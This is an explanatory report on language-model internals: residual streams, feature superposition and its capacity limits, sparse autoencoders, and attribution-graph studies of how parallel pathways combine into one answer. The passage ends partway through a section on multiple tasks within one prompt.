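# Whether Language Models Can Use All Their Internal Features at Once

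## How a language model turns internal features into one answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until those probabilities fit a very large body of writing. The trained weights store a vast amount of facts, grammar, programming skill and habits of style, and any one answer shows very little of it. Can a model use all of this at once, or at least everything relevant to the task? The question has more than one meaning, and each requires different evidence. Telling the meanings apart takes some knowledge of how the network produces an answer.

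### From a prompt to one token

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The model card for Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, a large model with public weights, lists 93 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position to another, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "Australia" and from "capital". A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position on its own, and often does the work of retrieving facts. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey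 of research on the internals of neural networks, give an update rule for layer l that comes to this:

h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

The final vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the components added across all the layers. Components that favour different answers can all contribute to this sum, and the total determines the answer.

In Kimi K3, a newer model, each layer draws selectively on earlier layers instead of summing them all equally, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many sub-networks (experts) and a router that runs only a few of them. Moonshot says the model runs 16 of 896 experts for each token, using 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights.

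After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position to predict the next token. It rescales this vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the last step as softmax, a function that turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum over the vocabulary, so a token whose score is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

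A forward pass is one run of the model from input to next-token scores. A short program outside the network then picks a token, either by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The program appends the token to the text, and the model runs again.

Each new pass reads the tokens already written, so an early choice can determine the rest. If the program draws "Syd", then "ney" is close to certain. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured this effect on trivia questions with Llama-3.1 8B. Uncertainty peaked at the first token of the answer and fell sharply after it. First-token uncertainty predicted whether the answer would be right nearly as well as the average uncertainty over all its tokens. The researchers then supplied the correct first token to 16 open models and let each model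 continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English answers longer than one token, while a random first token lowered accuracy in every model. A correct first token reveals part of the answer, so these corrections do not by themselves prove that the models had stored the facts.

### Features as directions

A neuron, a single number in a layer's output, usually represents more than one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which single neurons responded to several kinds of input. Most researchers therefore start from a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the text or task that the model represents internally, such as "this is French" or "this code has a bug".

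The working assumption is that each feature has a direction of its own in activation space, where an activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and token position. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a weighted sum:

activation = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ its strength. Projecting the activation onto d₁ gives an estimate of x₁. Barez and colleagues treat the scheme as a useful approximation, since some concepts fit curved surfaces better than straight lines. They also require that changing a feature changes the behaviour that goes with its concept, not just that the feature correlates with the concept.

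A space of 7,168 dimensions has room for only 7,168 directions at right angles to one another. Models appear to store far more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference: a strong feature also shifts the readings along overlapping directions, as if other features were faintly present. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks. When a network with two dimensions was given five features that were each usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature appeared only rarely, networks of this kind stored more features than they had dimensions, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several things are weaker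 evidence for it than they seem, since they can arise even where every feature could have had its own neuron.

To find features in a real model, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The dictionary can have millions of entries. Many are easy to label, but the model may not use some of them in its own computation.

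A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one chosen property from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that information. Low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too weak.

Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. One common method takes the average activation over prompts that a model refuses, subtracts the average over prompts that it answers, and adds a multiple of the difference during the forward pass. A positive multiple makes refusal more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of changing a model's behavior, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting changes the input and fine-tuning changes the weights, while steering leaves both unchanged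 and alters the activations computed from them.

### Three readings of the question

A feature is *stored* if some input would bring it up. It is *active* if the current activation has a clear component along its direction, and *used* if changing that component would change the output. With those terms in place, the opening question splits into three:

1. Can every stored feature be active at once?
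2. Can every feature relevant to a task be active and used at once?
3. Does everything the model knows or can do reach its answer?

Whether a language model can have every stored feature active at once depends on how many can be active before interference makes them unreadable. Activating all of them would not be useful in practice, since "this is French" and "this is Polish" would both be on during a question about Australia. The number of active features is also hard to measure. One widely used type of sparse autoencoder keeps the k largest entries for each activation and sets the rest to zero. The experimenter chooses k in advance, so the count of active features partly reflects that choice.

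Capacity is less of a concern for the features relevant to the task. Answering the Australian question requires the country, the idea of a capital and the expectation of a place name, and these few features should fit easily. It is less clear whether the model uses all of them. Removing a feature to see whether the output changes is a direct test, but it can mislead, because the output may stay the same if a second copy elsewhere in the network does the same job.

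Whether everything a model knows can reach its answer is a separate question from whether the model can use it all at once. A model that writes out intermediate steps runs a new forward pass for every token, so it can draw on different knowledge at different steps. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which gave the object of the fact and asked for its subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. A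 model may therefore be able to get most of what it knows into an answer in stages, even if it cannot hold everything active in one pass.

### What counts as the best answer

To judge whether a model could have given a better answer, this report defines its best answer as the highest-scoring one the same weights can produce on a task with checkable answers. Such tasks include arithmetic, programs with tests and questions with a reference answer, but not essays. The method can use any prompt, any number of samples and any intervention on activations, but not further training, because that changes the weights. The method also must not supply the answer, which rules out the first-token cue used by Sok and colleagues because it came from the answer key.

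Nobody can measure this quantity exactly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's evaluation gives only a lower bound, because it records what one team could elicit with its prompts, software and budget, and another team may elicit more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a test set-up. It cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on certain agentic tasks. A gap between a model's ordinary score and a higher one reached with the same weights therefore shows unused ability, but failure to find a gap is only weak evidence that the model has none.

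### Four explanations of one wrong answer

Suppose the model completes the Australian prompt with "Sydney". For simplicity, suppose also that each city is a single token and no other token is possible. The outcome then depends on the score for "Canberra" minus the score for "Sydney". In this invented example, that difference depends on the stored fact that Canberra is the capital and a loose association between Australia and its most famous city.

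| Explanation | Stored fact adds | Association adds | Gap | Chance of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is absent | 0 | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| It is present but inactive | 0 (would add 3 if active) | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| It is active but outweighed | 3 | −4 | −1 | 27% |
| The right answer was favoured and the draw went the other way | 3 | −2 | 1 | 73% |

A single answer of "Sydney" is consistent with every row. If the error came from an unlucky draw, repeating the prompt many times would reveal this, because "Canberra" would come up nearly three times in four. Greedy decoding would have avoided that error. But absent, inactive and outweighed knowledge give identical probabilities here, so no number of text outputs can distinguish between them.

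Trying other prompts can show that a model knows a fact, but failure on them is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If the model fills in "Canberra" at the end of an encyclopedia passage that does not contain the word, it had the knowledge. The encoding test of Calderon and colleagues relies on this logic. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that models had answered incorrectly in all 128 sampled attempts. They then trained the models further with rewards for correct answers, on questions that shared no facts with the test set. The retrained models answered 6–13% of the previously failed questions correctly, so at least some of the facts had probably been in the weights already.

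Success with a second prompt also doesn't show whether the fact was inactive under the first prompt or active but outweighed. To find out, researchers have to look at activations. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models prompts that assigned values to names, followed by filler text and a request for one of the values. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B returned the wrong value, a probe on the final layer's residual stream recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The information was clearly present, but the probe's accuracy does not show whether it had favoured the right output and been outweighed, or had no influence.

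*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a clear case of less reliable components outweighing reliable ones. The researchers studied how models close nested parentheses in code, and measured which token each component promoted on its own. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) favoured the right number of parentheses almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. Less reliable components also contributed to the same sum. When the researchers scaled up the reliable components, some models' accuracy rose from 0% to around 100%. The study covered one narrow task and seven models with at most 7 billion weights, so it is still unclear how often larger models fail in this way.

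## How many features can be active and readable at once, in theory

Whether a model can have all its features active at once depends largely on geometry. Let d be the number of dimensions in an activation, m the number of features the model stores, and k the number active at one moment. In superposition, m is larger than d. How large can k get before interference makes the features unreadable?

### Why a short vector cannot hold every combination

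*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, starts with two features that share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number when it is on, and the second subtracts 1. A 1 therefore means the first is on, −1 means the second is on, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel to 0. If each feature is on independently for 1% of inputs, both are on for one input in 10,000. Storing only one of the features would cause errors on one input in 100.

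*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, at a third of full strength, lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. White, with all three colours at full strength, and black, with none, both land on zero. No decoder, however complicated, can tell white from black, because both give it the same input. If at most two of the three colours are ever on, every mixture has its own point.

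In general, reading m strengths from d numbers means solving d equations in m unknowns. When m is larger than d, more than one set of strengths produces the same vector. Features that are only on or off also face a limit, because real activations have limited precision. A single number with unlimited precision could encode any on/off pattern, but an activation of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each holds only 131,072 bits. An arbitrary pattern over a million features takes a million bits, so superposition works only if most patterns never occur.

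The 2022 toy models of Elhage and colleagues arrived at such arrangements through training. These networks compressed a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector Wx, where the columns of W are the feature directions, and then tried to rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ compares the vector with each feature's direction. A negative offset b then pushes small amounts of interference below zero, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, 20 features of decreasing importance shared about 5 dimensions. Without the ReLU, the model kept only the most important features, one per dimension, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, it also fitted in extra features when they were rare, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions along a shared dimension.

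### Storing a feature linearly and reading it linearly

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies how d must grow with m and k. It distinguishes two properties that researchers often treat as one. A model *represents* features linearly if its activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. A feature is *linearly accessible* if some weighted sum of the activation's numbers recovers the feature's strength within a small error. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of this kind, and so does each neuron in the next layer before its non-linear step. The next layer can therefore use a linearly accessible feature without first decoding it.

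The weights that read a feature can differ from the feature's own direction. In one of the paper's examples, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each feature's reading vector is at right angles to the other feature's direction. Neither feature affects the other's reading, so both readings are exact. In general, the overlap between one feature's reading vector and the other features' directions has to be small. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and linear reading still works.

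With more features than dimensions, some of this overlap is unavoidable. The paper's results cover every possible combination of at most k active features out of m:

| How the features are read | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Non-linear decoding | order k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear reading | order k² log m is enough, and at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. The decoder searches all the sets of strengths that would produce the observed activation for the one with the smallest total. A single network layer doesn't do this kind of search. The second row is the paper's own contribution. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the search, but roughly quadruples the dimensions needed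 for linear reading. The total number of features, m, matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand stored features to a million about doubles the number of dimensions needed.

Garg and colleagues show that order k² log m dimensions are enough by choosing the directions at random, with each entry either +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two such directions is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. The chance that it exceeds some small number μ falls exponentially as dμ² grows, so with d of order (log m)/μ² there is a good chance that every pair overlaps by less than μ. If k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, the interference on any reading is then less than kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the interference below an error ε and gives d of order k²(log m)/ε². The square appears because the allowed overlap shrinks in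 proportion to 1/k, and the number of dimensions needed grows as the inverse square of that overlap.

The lower bound has to rule out cleverer arrangements, including ones where the reading vectors differ from the directions. Its proof uses a table of how strongly each feature's reading vector responds to every feature:

1. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, because each reading vector has to pick up its own feature. The table also has rank at most d, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most d of them.
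2. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair with a response above ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then shows that there are a great many such pairs. Some reading vector must respond this strongly to at least 2k other features.
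4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Activating exactly those k features pushes the reading off by more than ε, although the feature itself is off.

Adding an offset and a ReLU to the reading does not significantly change the bound. A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so if its output separates "on" from "off", a suitable threshold on the weighted sum does too. Garg and colleagues leave open what a two-layer decoder could achieve.

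### Typical combinations are much easier

The last step of that proof uses the combination of active features that causes the most interference. In ordinary text, the active features are unlikely to combine this way. Some overlaps raise a reading and others lower it, so much of the interference cancels.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this typical case, with random directions and a random set of k active features. Each active feature shifts the reading of another by about 1/√d, up or down. Like the steps of a random walk, k such shifts add up to about √k times one shift, so the interference is of order √(k/d). The same sum applies when researchers add several steering vectors to one activation.

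Typical and worst-case limits can differ greatly even for the same decoder. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed the formula from the 2022 toy models for on-or-off features. With well-spread directions, it identifies nearly all random combinations of up to order d/log m active features, but it handles every combination only up to about √d. Li and colleagues likewise find that the requirement returns to order k² log m if an adversary can choose the active features after seeing the directions.

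The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that an activation has 8,192 dimensions and the model stores 1,000,000 features in random directions. Every active feature has strength 1, and a reading above 1/2 counts as "on". The interference on each reading then roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(k/d). An inactive feature reads as "on" if its interference exceeds 1/2, which has a probability of at most about e^(−d/8k). For the expected number of such errors among m features to stay below one, it is enough that

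d ≥ 8k ln m

The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so k can be at most 8,192 / (8 × 13.8), or about 74.

| Active features | Typical interference (signal = 1) | Inactive features that read as on | Active features that read as off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0.10 | 0.07 on average | almost none |
| 200 | 0.16 | about 690 | almost none |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | about 76,000 | about 76 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | none left to misread | about 482,000 |

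With 200 active features, false readings outnumber true ones by more than three to one. With all one million active, the interference is about 11 times the signal and nearly half of the features read as off, so the readings provide almost no information about any individual feature.

The figure of 74 depends on the threshold and the reliability required, but every limit here is far below a million. Inactive features far outnumber active ones, so a threshold slightly above 1/2 works better, and Li and colleagues' formula for the best threshold raises the limit to about 117. Requiring a guarantee for every combination of active features lowers the limit. Garg and colleagues' random construction guarantees only 6 active features at these sizes. If an arrangement exists here in which all pairs of directions overlap equally, Ivanitskiy and colleagues' exact formula would give 45.

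A better arrangement of directions would hardly help a linear reader on average. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the average squared interference between pairs of features is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), provided that each reading vector gives its own feature the correct strength. At the sizes in the illustration, this minimum is 0.000121, and random directions give 0.000122.

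The feature directions found in trained models interfere with each other somewhat more than random directions do. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from a model's feed-forward layers. Even with the best linear reading, the average squared interference was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum, while random directions in matrices of matching shape were almost exactly at it. In the worst case, it also took 4 to 40 fewer active features than with random directions before some feature could no longer be read reliably. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned. This evidence about the model is indirect, because a sparse autoencoder only estimates its features, but it suggests that an illustration with random directions slightly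 overstates how many features can be read at once.

### Combining features costs more than reading them

A model has to combine features as well as read them. For example, it may need to react to a question in French, but not to other questions or other French text. Li and colleagues study this kind of combination, called a pairwise conjunction. Adding the readings of two features gives 2 if both are on, 1 if one is on and 0 if neither is, plus interference. A threshold of 3/2 then separates the first case from the other two.

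Their analysis requires one activation to supply the conjunctions of all pairs of features, which for a million features means about 500 billion outputs. It uses two standards of success. Under the stricter one, the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero. Under the other, the probability that every output is right must approach one. When k is extremely small compared with m, the required dimensions are:

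| Standard | Threshold at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors approaches zero | 16k ln m | 4k ln m |
| Probability of no errors approaches one | 8k ln m | 2k ln m |

The two standards differ because different outputs use the same feature readings. If interference makes the reading of one inactive feature far too high, that reading can cause errors in the conjunctions of that feature with every active one. Errors therefore come in large, rare bursts, which raise the average number of errors without making most activations wrong. In one simulation with an extremely large number of features, none of the 4,096 trials had errors, but the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

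In the illustration with 8,192 dimensions, k is not small enough for these simple formulas. The full formulas give a limit of about 29 to 44 active features, depending on the standard and the threshold. These figures are rough because even the full formulas become exact only as k grows large. This limit is well below the 74 to 117 features that the same activation could hold if they were read one at a time.

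Forty active features form 780 pairs. If the next layer computed the conjunction of every pair of features and stored the results in the same way, it would have 780 active outputs, about ten times as many as can stay readable in 8,192 dimensions. A network that combines features can therefore keep only some of the combinations.

The number of weights also limits how many combinations a network can specify. Shi and colleagues review a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of conjunctions. Specifying an ordered list of n conjunctions takes about n log n bits, and a layer of width d has only about d² weights to hold them. With fixed depth and precision, the number of conjunctions can therefore grow only about as fast as d²/log d. By contrast, the number of features that can be stored grows exponentially with d, as long as few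 are active. The limit applies to networks that must handle any list, and a single special function may need far fewer weights.

### When active features belong together

All these estimates assume that the active features are unrelated. In real text, features often occur together. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than average to mention December, and a model can exploit such correlations.

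In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on real word patterns, using the same kind of small network as the 2022 toy models. They split Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. The network had to compress these lists into far fewer dimensions and then rebuild them. It placed words that occur together in similar directions, so that "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". This interference usually pushed the reading towards the right answer. The months formed a circle in calendar order, a shape researchers have also found in real language models.

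The mathematics is simplest for a network without a ReLU. If the strengths of all the features vary in no more independent ways than the network has dimensions, the best such network rebuilds every feature exactly. For example, if a feature's direction has a squared length of 0.3, the feature supplies 30% of its own reading, and interference from related features supplies the other 70%. This interference is proportional to the feature's true strength, so the network doesn't need to filter it out.

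Real text only approximately fits this condition, so some interference remains and can make absent words look present. For instance, a passage about tax deadlines in December could raise the reading for "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues found that a network can combine both methods, arranging related features so that most of the interference helps and using a ReLU with a negative offset to remove some of the rest.

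How far a network relies on helpful interference depends on its size and training. In a test with 12 features related in a circle, networks with fewer than 6 dimensions represented them in a circle, while those with 6 to 10 dimensions represented them as opposite pairs, the arrangement that suits unrelated features. On the Wikipedia data, clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800. The clusters returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because sharing directions among related features takes less total weight. Language models are usually trained with weight decay and store many features per dimension, so they may well share directions in the same way, but the experiment covered only word lists in a small network.

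The number of related features active at once can therefore exceed the illustration's limit of 74. A passage about Christmas could activate hundreds of them, and their readings would reinforce one another. But an activation with d dimensions cannot hold more than d strengths that vary independently. If 10,000 word features vary in only 200 independent ways, 200 dimensions can hold them all, but the features carry only 200 separate pieces of information.

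### From all features to the relevant ones

A model that stores many more features than it has dimensions cannot have all of them active and readable at once. Better thresholds, better directions and related features all raise the number that can be active together, but none of them lets a model read a million independent features from a few thousand numbers.

It is much less clear whether a model can activate and use every *relevant* feature at once. One measurement put the number of concepts a model holds ready for reasoning at about 25 at a time, well within the limits above. A hard proof or a large program might need many more, and we can't predict how many from capacity theory.

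The limits apply to each activation separately, and a model computes many activations. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 activations at every layer, and attention can bring information from any of them to a later position. One position can hold the details of a name while another holds an instruction. Later layers can also drop features that are no longer needed and compute new ones in their place. A model can therefore use far more features than any single activation could keep readable. The limit still applies at the final position, where one vector has to contain everything the model will use to predict the next token.

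Capacity theory also describes what a reader could recover from an activation, which the model itself may not use. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Kaarel Hänni and coauthors in which every pairwise conjunction of the input features to suitable untrained random networks can be read out with the right weights. Nothing in those networks depends on the conjunctions. Researchers have to follow a trained model's computation through its layers to find out which features contribute to its answer.

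## How parallel internal pathways combine into one output

A language model usually reaches an answer through several pathways that run at the same time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced these pathways in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They found several parallel pathways on almost every prompt they examined, some supporting the same answer and others competing. How the pathways combine determines how much of the active information affects the output.

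### How researchers trace an answer

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates how the model's feed-forward layers turn input into output instead of only describing an activation. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token, counted across all layers rather than in a single activation.

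Putting the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. For each prompt, the researchers fix its attention patterns at the values from the original model. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

input to feature t = sum over earlier nodes s of (activation of s × weight from s to t)

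Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential part and group related features by hand. They then suppress a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

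For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step path.

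### Adding evidence

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. One pathway uses the approximate size of the two numbers and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another uses the final 6 and 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

Adding scores works so well here because softmax turns added scores into multiplied odds. In an invented example, the answer must be a number from 0 to 99. One pathway adds 5 to the scores of the ten numbers from 88 to 97, and the other adds 5 to the scores of the ten numbers that end in 5. Either pathway alone gives 95 a probability of 9%, the same as nine other numbers. Together they give it 89%. In Haiku, the pathways also combine before the output, in a feature for sums that end in 95.

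Ameisen and colleagues confirmed that the pathways are largely separate by suppressing features in each one. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the last-digit pathway failed but the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the approximate-size features disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last digit.

The last-digit pathway needs an intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads both numbers directly receives one amount from each number, plus a constant. Its inputs must therefore satisfy

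input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

If a feature for "the sum is 5" only adds a separate contribution from each number, and it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then it must also wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Haiku avoids this with features for particular pairs, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which then activate features for the sum. Some combinations therefore take more than one layer, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

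The same pair feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic citations, it helped Haiku predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995. Replacing it with the feature for two final 9s changed the predicted year to 1998. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of which pathways it used.

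Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) had earlier found a similar kind of addition in factual recall. *Summing Up the Facts* studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They multiplied each attention head's output by the model's output matrix, which gives the head's direct contribution to every token's score. Some heads attended to the subject and promoted words related to the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others attended to the words "country of" and promoted many countries. Some heads did both, and the feed-forward layers also promoted many countries. All of these mechanisms raised the score of "Italy", though most could not produce the right answer alone.

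Chughtai and colleagues found that one of the attention heads that read the subject still promoted "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan came from. Irrelevant facts can thus be active in the same forward pass as relevant ones, and the model outputs the right answer because more components support it.

Attribution graphs later showed the same pattern at the level of features. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer test model the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One pathway ran from the name to basketball, and another ran from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing the start of either pathway greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but affected the other pathway less. Lindsey and colleagues found both pathways in Haiku too.

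Pathways can also supply different parts of one answer. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, features largely shared across the three languages represent the ideas of opposite and size, while separate features track the language. The researchers could change each part without disturbing the others. In an informal follow-up, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared English paragraphs with their French translations. The two versions usually shared more active features in the last sentence than in the first, while unrelated sentences tended to share fewer. This suggests the model activates more of the relevant features as it reads more context.

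### Suppressing a rival

A pathway can also help an answer by lowering the score of a competing answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement followed by a prompt for the true one, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small still scored the false answer higher than the true one in 96% of 10,000 tests, and the larger Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

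In GPT-2, the scores of both answers rose through the layers, so the stored fact was active but outweighed. Two attention heads supplied about 70% of the total push towards the fact, mainly by attending to "Google" and lowering its score rather than by raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the fact scored higher in half the tests. The same change to three heads in Pythia had a similar effect. "Google" is arguably the right answer, since the prompt is a request for a redefinition, but the result shows how a small change in the balance can bring out a fact that is already active in the model.

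It is less clear that a few heads play this role in newer models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia, but found much less specialisation among the heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

Haiku uses suppression to decide whether to answer. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, features for sports pushed the model towards naming one, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated these known-name and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

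The suppression depends partly on whether the name is familiar, but a model can recognise a name without having the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for known names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. In principle, a model could also have the right fact but decline because it does not recognise the name. These features are only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most interventions needed activations far above their natural strength.

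### Keeping alternatives open

Pathways for different answers can stay active together for some time. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced the choice of "like" earlier in that line. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

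In a sample of 25 other poems, the researchers added features for a chosen final word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

In a medical example, features for a second diagnosis were active but determined the answer only after the researchers suppressed the features for the stronger one. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked for one more symptom to check. Haiku activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When the preeclampsia features were suppressed, it suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile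 duct disorder.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They counted a model as planning only if its features for a planned word both caused it to write that word later and shaped the words leading up to it. One test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the planned word "accountant" requires "an" before it. The 14-billion-weight model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

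The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters give unusually direct evidence that a relevant feature can be too weak to determine the output. They had features for the planned word, but far fewer were active when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an". Multiplying the activations of these features by five made "an" much more likely in the failed cases. In a related test, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

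Planning a whole line was harder. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of its couplets, but mostly by looking back for the rhyme sound as it neared the end of the second line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The rhyme therefore affected the last word without reliably shaping the rest of the line, whereas in Haiku it shaped both.

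### Several tasks in one pass

A prompt can also keep several whole tasks active. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed 20 examples of each of several tasks in one prompt. In one case, the examples gave sums in digits, English, French or Spanish, and the prompt ended with "91 + 83". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, which together account for 98% of the distribution. The researchers describe this as a weighted average over tasks:

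P(answer) ≈ sum over tasks of P(answer if this is the task) × P(this is the task)

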